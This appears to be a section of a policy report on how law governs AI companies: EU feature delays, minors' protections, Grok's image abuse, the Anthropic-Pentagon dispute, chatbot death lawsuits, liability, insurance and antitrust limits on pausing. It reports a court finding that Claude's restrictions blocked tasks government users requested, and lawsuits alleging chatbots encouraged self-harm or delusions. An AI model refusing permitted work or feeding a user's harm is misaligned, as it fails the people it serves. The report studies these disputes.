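Both companies faced real legal risks. Privacy fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover, or about $5.4 billion on Meta's 2023 revenue. But a company can have a sincere legal concern and still use the delay to lobby. In September 2024 Meta organized an open letter warning that Europe would fall behind in AI unless it applied its rules more consistently. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending privacy law to say that companies may rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI. Meta had wanted this, but so had many European companies, and the Commission was already trying to cut regulation to help the economy, so the missing features were probably a minor cause of the proposal.

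Withholding a product also costs more for a company that charges for it. If a quarter of the hypothetical developer's revenue came from the EU, a nine-month absence would cost it $375 million. Meta lost little immediate income because its chatbot was free.

### Protections for minors

Chatbot companies began adding protections for teenagers after families sued over suicides and other harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set quiet hours, turn off voice and image generation, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. In January 2026 OpenAI added age prediction, which uses a person's behavior to estimate whether they are under 18. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage settings, and adults can prove their age to remove them.

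Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went further and said on October 29, 2025, that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. The day before, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

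California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. Every operator must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

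On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that it would amount to a complete ban. Character.AI voluntarily adopted a limit that California had just declined to require. The lawsuits and the Senate bill are more likely explanations for its decision than SB 243.

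The word "knows" gives a company a reason to avoid learning its users' ages, because estimating age brings duties that a competitor can avoid by not doing so. From January 1, 2027, another California law will narrow this gap by requiring operating systems and app stores to send apps an age signal. Developers who receive the signal will count as knowing the user's age range. Washington State's chatbot law, due to take effect the same day, also restricts manipulative techniques that keep minors engaged. The hypothetical developer would benefit from building age estimation and parental controls now, because it could use the same system in every state.

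### Grok's image tools

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X could use Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress real people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

X made its main changes before the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act on January 26. On January 9 it limited image generation in Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers. On January 14 it said that it would stop all users from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation, and the Commission had ordered X to preserve documents. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still produce some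 sexualized images of people even when told that those people had not consented.

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports never assessed Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission's investigation still had no outcome in early December 2026, when a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle questions the value of adding rules when the Commission has yet to enforce the existing ones. The new ban gives officials a clearer prohibition, since they need not first show that a platform assessed its risks badly, but it will also depend on enforcement.

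### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred it from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

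On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, and the second treated it as essential to national security.

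Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March the Pentagon issued formal designations under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
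|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | The order to agencies, the ban on contractors and the designation under a defense procurement statute | The designation under a 2018 supply chain security law |
| Decision | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon had good grounds to doubt that Claude would be reliable |
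| Practical effect | Contractors may use Claude in unrelated work | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar it from defense work |

The courts disagreed in part about what Anthropic could do to a model the military already had. The San Francisco court found that Anthropic had no access to the model and could not technically enforce its terms. It also noted that a Pentagon official told Anthropic they were "very close" to a deal the day after the supply chain risk designation was completed. The appeals court majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter later versions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

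Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading fits the idea of sabotage better, because a saboteur would not write the restrictions into the contract. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to do so.

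### OpenAI's different contract

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its clause on autonomous weapons prohibits the system from independently directing them only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

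OpenAI relies more on technical control. It runs the model on cloud servers, not on drones or other devices. It also keeps its own safety filters and involves employees with security clearances. OpenAI says the contract locks in current laws and policies, so later changes could not loosen the limits. On March 2 the parties added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. They also excluded intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which would need to sign a new agreement.

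Critics doubted that these protections were as strong as OpenAI claimed. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the surveillance claim "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof. The amendment addressed part of the complaint about surveillance, but outsiders still cannot check how the Pentagon uses the model.

The comparison with OpenAI weakens the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. OpenAI can update filters on a system the military is using, which gives it more practical power to block a task than the San Francisco court found Anthropic to have. If a supplier's control were the main danger, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried officials at least as much. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI accepted the principle that the government may use the model for anything lawful.

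### Government purchasing as legal pressure

A government can change a product without passing a law by writing a condition into its purchasing contracts, because companies that want the business will comply. Hegseth did this in January 2026 when he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use. A vendor can normally decline and lose only that customer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position by arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. That is a good reason to choose another vendor, and even the San Francisco court agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so.

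The pressure is much greater when the government also restricts whom its contractors can deal with. Suppose the invented developer earned $40 million a year from the Pentagon and $500 million from companies that also hold defense contracts. Losing the Pentagon's business would cost it 2 percent of its revenue, but a ban like Hegseth's could cost it 27 percent. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions in 2026 alone.

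### Who gave way

| Case | Official demand | Product change | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Privacy notices, opt-outs and age checks | Made within a month | OpenAI, though it later defeated the fine |
| Meta AI in the EU | Delay training on public posts | Launched nine months late, with easier objections to training | Mostly Meta |
| Apple Intelligence in the EU | Open platforms to rivals | Launched on iPhones five months after the US | Apple, for these features |
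| Chatbots for minors | Crisis procedures, reminders and limits on sexual content | Parental controls, age estimation and some bans | Companies, often before a law required it |
| Grok | Reduce the risk of illegal images | Limits on editing pictures of real people | X, in part |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Allow all lawful uses | None to the two disputed limits | Neither side |

Companies complied fastest when the change was easy and the penalty was immediate. OpenAI could rewrite a sign-up page in days, and each day of delay kept it out of Italy. Meta and Apple could wait longer because their main products stayed on sale in Europe, but rivals were winning users there. Anthropic faced the largest threat but refused to remove its limits, saying that doing so would contradict its founding purpose. The Pentagon could also refuse to give way because OpenAI was ready to supply it.

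The hypothetical developer should therefore expect to gain time by withholding a feature more often than it changes a rule. If it doubts that a feature is lawful in the EU, it could launch the product without it and name the provision that causes the doubt, so that regulators could clarify it. If it wants to sell to the military, it should settle which uses it will forbid before other customers come to depend on its defense business.

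### Whether missing features turn users against regulation

Withholding a feature builds opposition to regulation only if users miss the feature and blame the rule rather than the company. There is some evidence that users miss what is withheld. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers' output in Italy and elsewhere in Europe after ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy. Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for getting around the block rose. People evidently wanted ChatGPT back, but the study did not measure their views on privacy law.

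Politicians' reactions are easier to observe. Within days of the Garante's order, Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called it disproportionate. His criticism shows how a popular product can gain political allies, but he was reacting to an official order. When Meta or Apple chooses to withhold a feature, users have more reason to suspect the company's motives.

Limits can also win a company support. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the day after Anthropic's deadline passed. The downloads partly reflect publicity, though, and few of the new users would have wanted Claude to direct a weapon, so most gave up nothing by siding with the company.

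Polls on whether people want more or less AI regulation do not show whether losing a product changes their views. Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people before and after a feature disappeared and asking whom they blamed. Apple's delay offered a natural comparison because it affected iPhone owners in the EU but not those in neighboring Switzerland.

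## Answering for harm in court

Only the attorneys general can seek penalties under the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so an injured person must rely on tort law, the general rules on compensation for wrongful harm. Families have used it to sue chatbot makers since 2024. Several have reached settlements, but as of October 25, 2026, no US court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026).

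### The steps of a negligence claim

In the invented incident of March 2027, a model that the developer was using internally changed settings in a hospital's control system. Suppose a patient was hurt and sues the developer for negligence. The patient has to prove four things:

1. **Duty.** A company generally owes reasonable care to people whom its conduct could foreseeably injure, even if they never dealt with it. The developer would argue that nobody could have foreseen a coding model reaching a hospital. The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 makes that argument harder.
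2. **Breach.** The developer was careless, for example in leaving the model connected to outside networks.
3. **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the company's carelessness, and the connection between them is close enough for the law to hold the company responsible.
4. **Damage.** The patient suffered a loss that the law recognizes, such as medical costs or lost earnings.

American judges sometimes explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if it skips a precaution when:

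cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

If isolating the model from outside networks would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point, the precaution was worth $5 million and the company should have taken it. In practice nobody knows these probabilities precisely, so lawyers argue about industry custom and the company's own documents. The safety framework that California requires the company to publish would help the patient's case if the company had ignored it.

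The developer could reduce what it owes by showing that the hospital had also been careless, for instance by reusing passwords. It could not rely on its terms of service, because the patient never accepted them. In California, it also could not argue that the model had acted on its own, because a state law, AB 316, has barred that defense since January 2026 for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI involved.

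### Defective designs and missing warnings

Claimants can also sue under product liability law. In most states, the seller of a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries the product causes, however careful the seller was. Two kinds of defect matter most for AI.

A design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect or, under a different test, if its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a feasible safer design. Under California's version of the second test, once claimants show that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. A chatbot's missing age check could be a design defect if adding one was practical. In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury.

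Both depend on whether software counts as a product. The traditional definition covers physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by mushroom pickers who fell ill after relying on an encyclopedia, because the error was in the book's ideas. Like the encyclopedia, a chatbot provides text, but it also has settings, memory and safeguards that a company designs.

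Courts have disagreed about social media apps, which raise the same problem. In 2023 a California judge dismissed product liability claims against social media companies but allowed a negligence claim, according to *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). Negligence was enough by itself in March 2026, when a jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The article argues that California should extend product liability to such features.

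The patient in the invented case might do better with a negligence claim anyway, because strict product liability normally applies only to products a company has put on the market. The developer was using the model internally and had not sold it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed the first major chatbot case in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI. She sued the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. The founders had by then returned to Google in a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

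In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as missing age verification and reporting tools, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". That distinction lets a claimant avoid the mushroom-book problem, but it can be hard to apply. For example, when a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to keep talking, the encouragement is both a design choice and a series of sentences.

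Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Conway wrote in the order, as quoted by Courthouse News, that the company had compared its app with protected media without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

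Free-speech advocates think Conway was wrong. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that developers make expressive decisions when they train and fine-tune a model, so the model transmits their expression. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticizes the ruling. Developers do shape a model's tone and refusals, but they don't choose each answer, and few would say they meant to urge a child toward self-harm. Even if the output is speech, a claim over missing age checks could survive, because a company can add them without changing what it says to adults.

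No higher court considered the question in this case. The parties announced a settlement in principle in January 2026, and Garcia ended the case on October 15. Moen reports that the agreement was part of a global settlement with many claimants. Its terms are not on the court's docket. Conway's order therefore remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which other courts can follow or ignore.

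### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one had intervened. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), one of their main design arguments was that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but had not used the same technology for conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help show that a safer design was feasible.

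In its answer, OpenAI mainly disputed causation. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had broken its terms of use. An earlier illness does not automatically defeat such a claim, since a company can be responsible for making a danger worse. But the jury would have to decide what would have happened without ChatGPT, which the chat logs cannot fully establish.

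In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 California suits, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's order (2026) lists Raine among them. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Some of the users were adults. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, whose family blames an upgrade to the model GPT-4o.

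Suits over harm to a user's victims face an extra obstacle, because the user's crime comes between the chatbot and the harm. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. The executor of her estate alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusions, Courthouse News reported. In April 2026, a judge allowed a separate federal suit by Soelberg's own estate to continue on purely procedural grounds, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

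The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replies that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The case matters for frontier risk because a victim of an AI-assisted bioweapon or cyberattack would face the same defense. A developer would find it harder to call such an attack unforeseeable if its own tests had shown its model could help with one.

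| Case | Harm alleged | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Settled; ended in October |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Pending in the coordinated California cases |
| Lyons v. OpenAI | Soelberg's suicide | Pending in federal court |
| Florida State University suit | Death in a mass shooting | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it |
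| Eight state attorneys general v. OpenAI | False assurances of safety; collection of children's data | Filed on October 14 |

Plaintiffs keep bringing new kinds of claims. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept their daughter alive. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) describes a suit by the parents of a 13-year-old who spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with Google's AI.

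The states' suits may be easier to win than the families'. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they rely mainly on consumer protection law and accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. To show that a company misled customers, a state generally does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so a court may consider the Hugging Face hack even though California's incident law did not cover it. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

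Courts can also order a company to act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a California judge told OpenAI to keep a user's account blocked after his former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model could not have complied with such an order.

### Section 230

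Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects Facebook, for example, when a user posts a libel. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, so her order offers no guidance on whether the defense will work for OpenAI, which has raised it in Raine.

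The wording favors claimants because a chatbot's answer is new text that the developer's model helps to create, which makes it hard to describe as somebody else's information. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection. A developer could argue that the model only recombines what other people wrote, or that the user's prompt shaped the result. These arguments would be more persuasive for a search tool that quotes a web page than for a companion chatbot.

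Social media companies have a stronger claim to Section 230 protection than AI companies do, because their users write the posts. Yet a California judge rejected their defense again in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial, according to *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025). The law still protects companies when a claim depends on other people's content. A federal judge applied it to fraudulent apps that others had put in Google's store, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

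A company that loses the immunity argument can still raise the ordinary defenses. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites a federal case in New York that overcame the immunity defense but failed because the state's product liability law required a physical injury and the plaintiffs had claimed addiction.

### The EU's new product liability rules

EU member states must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive, adopted in 2024, replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after the 2026 deadline. It treats software as a product, including AI and software that people use online. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. American courts are still divided over whether software is a product.

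Liability is strict. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes each easier to prove:

- **Evidence.** If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- **Defect.** The court presumes a defect if the company withholds that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
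- **Cause.** The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- **Complexity.** If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. These rules matter for AI because the developer holds the logs, test results and weights, while the victim may have only the text on a screen. American claimants can already demand documents through pretrial discovery, but courts in many EU countries have traditionally ordered much less disclosure.

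Suppose the hypothetical developer launches its model in the EU in April 2027, and a French user with depression suffers a medically recognized psychological injury after months of conversations. The user could seek compensation under the directive, which covers such injuries. If the company refused to produce its safety tests, the court would presume the model defective. Breaking the EU AI Act might also lead to this presumption, although lawyers could dispute which of the Act's duties count as safety rules for this purpose.

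The company's best defense would be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it released the model. Some countries may exclude this defense for certain products. The company also remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls, so it could not avoid liability for them by showing that the first version was safe.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital could not use it to recover the cost of repairing its systems. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It also does not treat information as a product, so defendants could raise the mushroom-book argument again when a chatbot's only fault was a wrong answer.

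In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims that require proof of fault, including some discrimination claims. If a company had breached a duty of care, courts would have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among legislators. Many governments and companies thought the directive duplicated the new product rules and the AI Act, and the Commission was trying to cut regulation. Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, objected that victims would now face different rules in each country.

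National courts have begun to fill gaps in the law. According to DLA Piper (2026), a German court rejected a company's argument that its chatbot was a third party and ordered the company to stop the chatbot's false claims. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

### Harm larger than the company

Damages give a company less reason for care once the possible harm exceeds its assets. Suppose the invented developer's model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm:

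expected harm = 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion

expected payment = 0.1% × $20 billion of assets = $20 million

The company would bear 2 percent of the expected harm, even if every victim sued and won. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a safeguard costing $100 million would halve the risk. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it would be worth its cost to society, but it would save the company only $10 million in expected damages. Shareholders could lose more than the company's assets if its market value exceeded those assets. But even if the company were worth $100 billion, halving the risk would reduce their expected loss by only $50 million, half the cost of the safeguard.

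The gap disappears for smaller accidents. A 1 percent chance of $1 billion in harm would cost the developer the full expected $10 million if victims could prove their cases. Liability therefore gives the company a good reason to prevent a hospital accident but too little reason to prevent a pandemic. It also does not require officials to predict how a product will fail, which is useful because AI failures keep surprising developers.

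Even after ordinary lawsuits, a developer may have little money left for claimants, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows. The company filed on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a license to Character.AI's intellectual property. The company blamed both high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Anyone with a new claim may have to compete with its other creditors. Naming Google as a defendant gave the first families a much richer company to pursue.

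Large companies can pay much more. In August 2026 a judge approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states over harm to young users, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. That amount is 86 percent of the invented developer's assets but less than 2 percent of $1 trillion.

### Three proposed remedies

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes changes that would make developers pay for more of the risk.

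One proposal is strict liability for harm from frontier AI, similar to the rule for blasting with explosives. Victims would no longer have to identify the precaution a developer should have taken, which may be impossible when even experts don't know how to make a model safe. Developers would also have to consider whether to build a risky model at all, since taking reasonable care would not protect them from liability. Critics object that developers would pay for the harm their models do while much of the benefit goes to others, so they might hold back useful products. Strict liability could also make a developer pay for harm that a criminal chose to cause with its model. And it doesn't solve the problem of developers whose assets are too small to cover the harm. If victims had a 30 percent chance of proving negligence, strict liability would raise the developer's expected payment from $6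 million to $20 million, which is still only 2 percent of the expected harm.

Weil would address the limit on assets with punitive damages for near misses. If a company's carelessness caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add damages for the larger risk while the company could still pay. In the example, the company escapes $980 million of the expected harm. If there were a 10 percent chance that the same carelessness would first cause a small accident, damages of $9.8 billion for that accident would close the gap:

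10% × $9.8 billion = $980 million

If the chance were 1 percent, however, the court would have to award $98 billion, which the company again could not pay. Some catastrophes might also happen without a near miss beforehand.

The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's actual loss would rarely be acceptable. If the small accident caused $100 million in damage, that would limit the award to less than $1 billion, about a tenth of what the calculation requires. The court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, which gives Weil's approach some support. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so legislators would have to change that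 rule.

Compulsory insurance would help pay for damages that the developer could not afford. If the law required $100 billion of coverage and the 0.1 percent chance was annual, expected claims from the trillion-dollar risk would be $100 million a year, and the premium would have to be at least that high. An insurer that charged less for safer models would give the developer a reason to reduce the risk before any accident. The insurer would also have its own money at stake when it inspected the company.

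Insurance would be hard to find because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and one flaw in a popular model could injure thousands of policyholders at once. American nuclear law addresses a similar problem by requiring reactor operators to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site and contribute to a shared pool after an accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the operators' liability is capped at that total. A similar pool for AI laboratories would pay victims more than one failed company could, and would give members a reason to watch one another. But it would make careful companies pay for careless ones, and a $16 billion cap would be less than the hypothetical developer's own assets.

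### How insurers have responded

Insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers stop covering certain injuries arising from generative AI under a company's general liability policy. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

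AI laboratories have found only modest insurance coverage. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one source said the figure was lower. The full $300 million would cover 0.03 percent of a trillion-dollar disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering setting aside investors' money for claims.

Some specialist firms sell insurance for AI. Armilla offers policies, backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters, for losses when an AI product performs badly, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. Such policies may help a bank that fears its chatbot will give bad advice, but they are far too small to cover a catastrophe. A law that made developers buy $100 billion of coverage today would therefore probably act as a ban unless the government provided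 some of that coverage.

### Bills to expand or limit liability

Legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting liability. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, two weeks after Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before Hawley's subcommittee. The bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* explains. It would settle by statute whether software is a product.

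The RISE Act, proposed by Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis, would make AI developers immune from suit when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their tool and a client is harmed. Developers would qualify only if they had published specified information about the model and had not acted recklessly. Lummis argues that professionals should remain responsible for their advice and need documentation to judge the tools they use. However, a doctor may be unable to detect an error that the developer could have fixed.

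| Bill | Effect on developers | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Product liability for AI systems | Durbin and Hawley | Not law; expires January 3, 2027 |
| RISE Act (federal) | Immunity when professionals use a documented tool | Lummis | Not law; expires January 3, 2027 |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Strict liability for some injuries to people who were not using the model | State Senator Victoria Gu | Stalled in 2025 |
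| Illinois SB 3444 | Shield against claims over catastrophes | OpenAI; Anthropic opposed it | Not enacted |
| California SB 813, early version | Defense for developers certified by a private body | State Senator Jerry McNerney and Fathom | Governor signed a later version on independent assessors in 2026 |

The Illinois bill would have shielded a developer from liability when its model contributed to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, provided the developer published safety and transparency reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. Supporters of such bills argue that companies will follow safety standards more readily if doing so protects them from unpredictable juries. But this bill would have removed liability where developers already expect to pay too little, in return mainly for documents that California requires anyway.

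Medical device law offers a better basis for deciding when to shield developers from liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked state injury claims over a heart catheter because federal officials had examined the device's safety and effectiveness in detail before approving it. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a pacemaker that reached the market through a much lighter review. By that reasoning, an AI developer would have a fair claim to protection if a competent authority had tested its model and approved the safeguards, but not if the developer had only filed a safety framework that no official has to approve.

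## Competing and cooperating under antitrust law

Developers caught in a race might prefer that they all slow down together, but agreeing to do so could be illegal. Courts and competition authorities ask three main questions:

- Have rivals agreed to restrain trade? Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies in the United States, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaties applies in Europe.
- Has a dominant firm unfairly excluded others? Section 2 of the Sherman Act and Article 102 apply.
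- Would a merger or partnership substantially reduce competition? The Clayton Act applies in the United States, and the EU and the United Kingdom have their own merger rules.

### Agreeing to delay training

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output usually belong to this group. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a court could also treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

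Felstead considers a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the danger was under control. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal agreement among the companies is the riskiest option. It is easier to defend a scheme in which each company signs a separate contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. The terms that would make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

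Safety is a weak defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But preventing harm to outsiders is harder to fit into antitrust law than making a chatbot more reliable for its buyers, because protecting strangers from a pandemic does not make the chatbot market more competitive.

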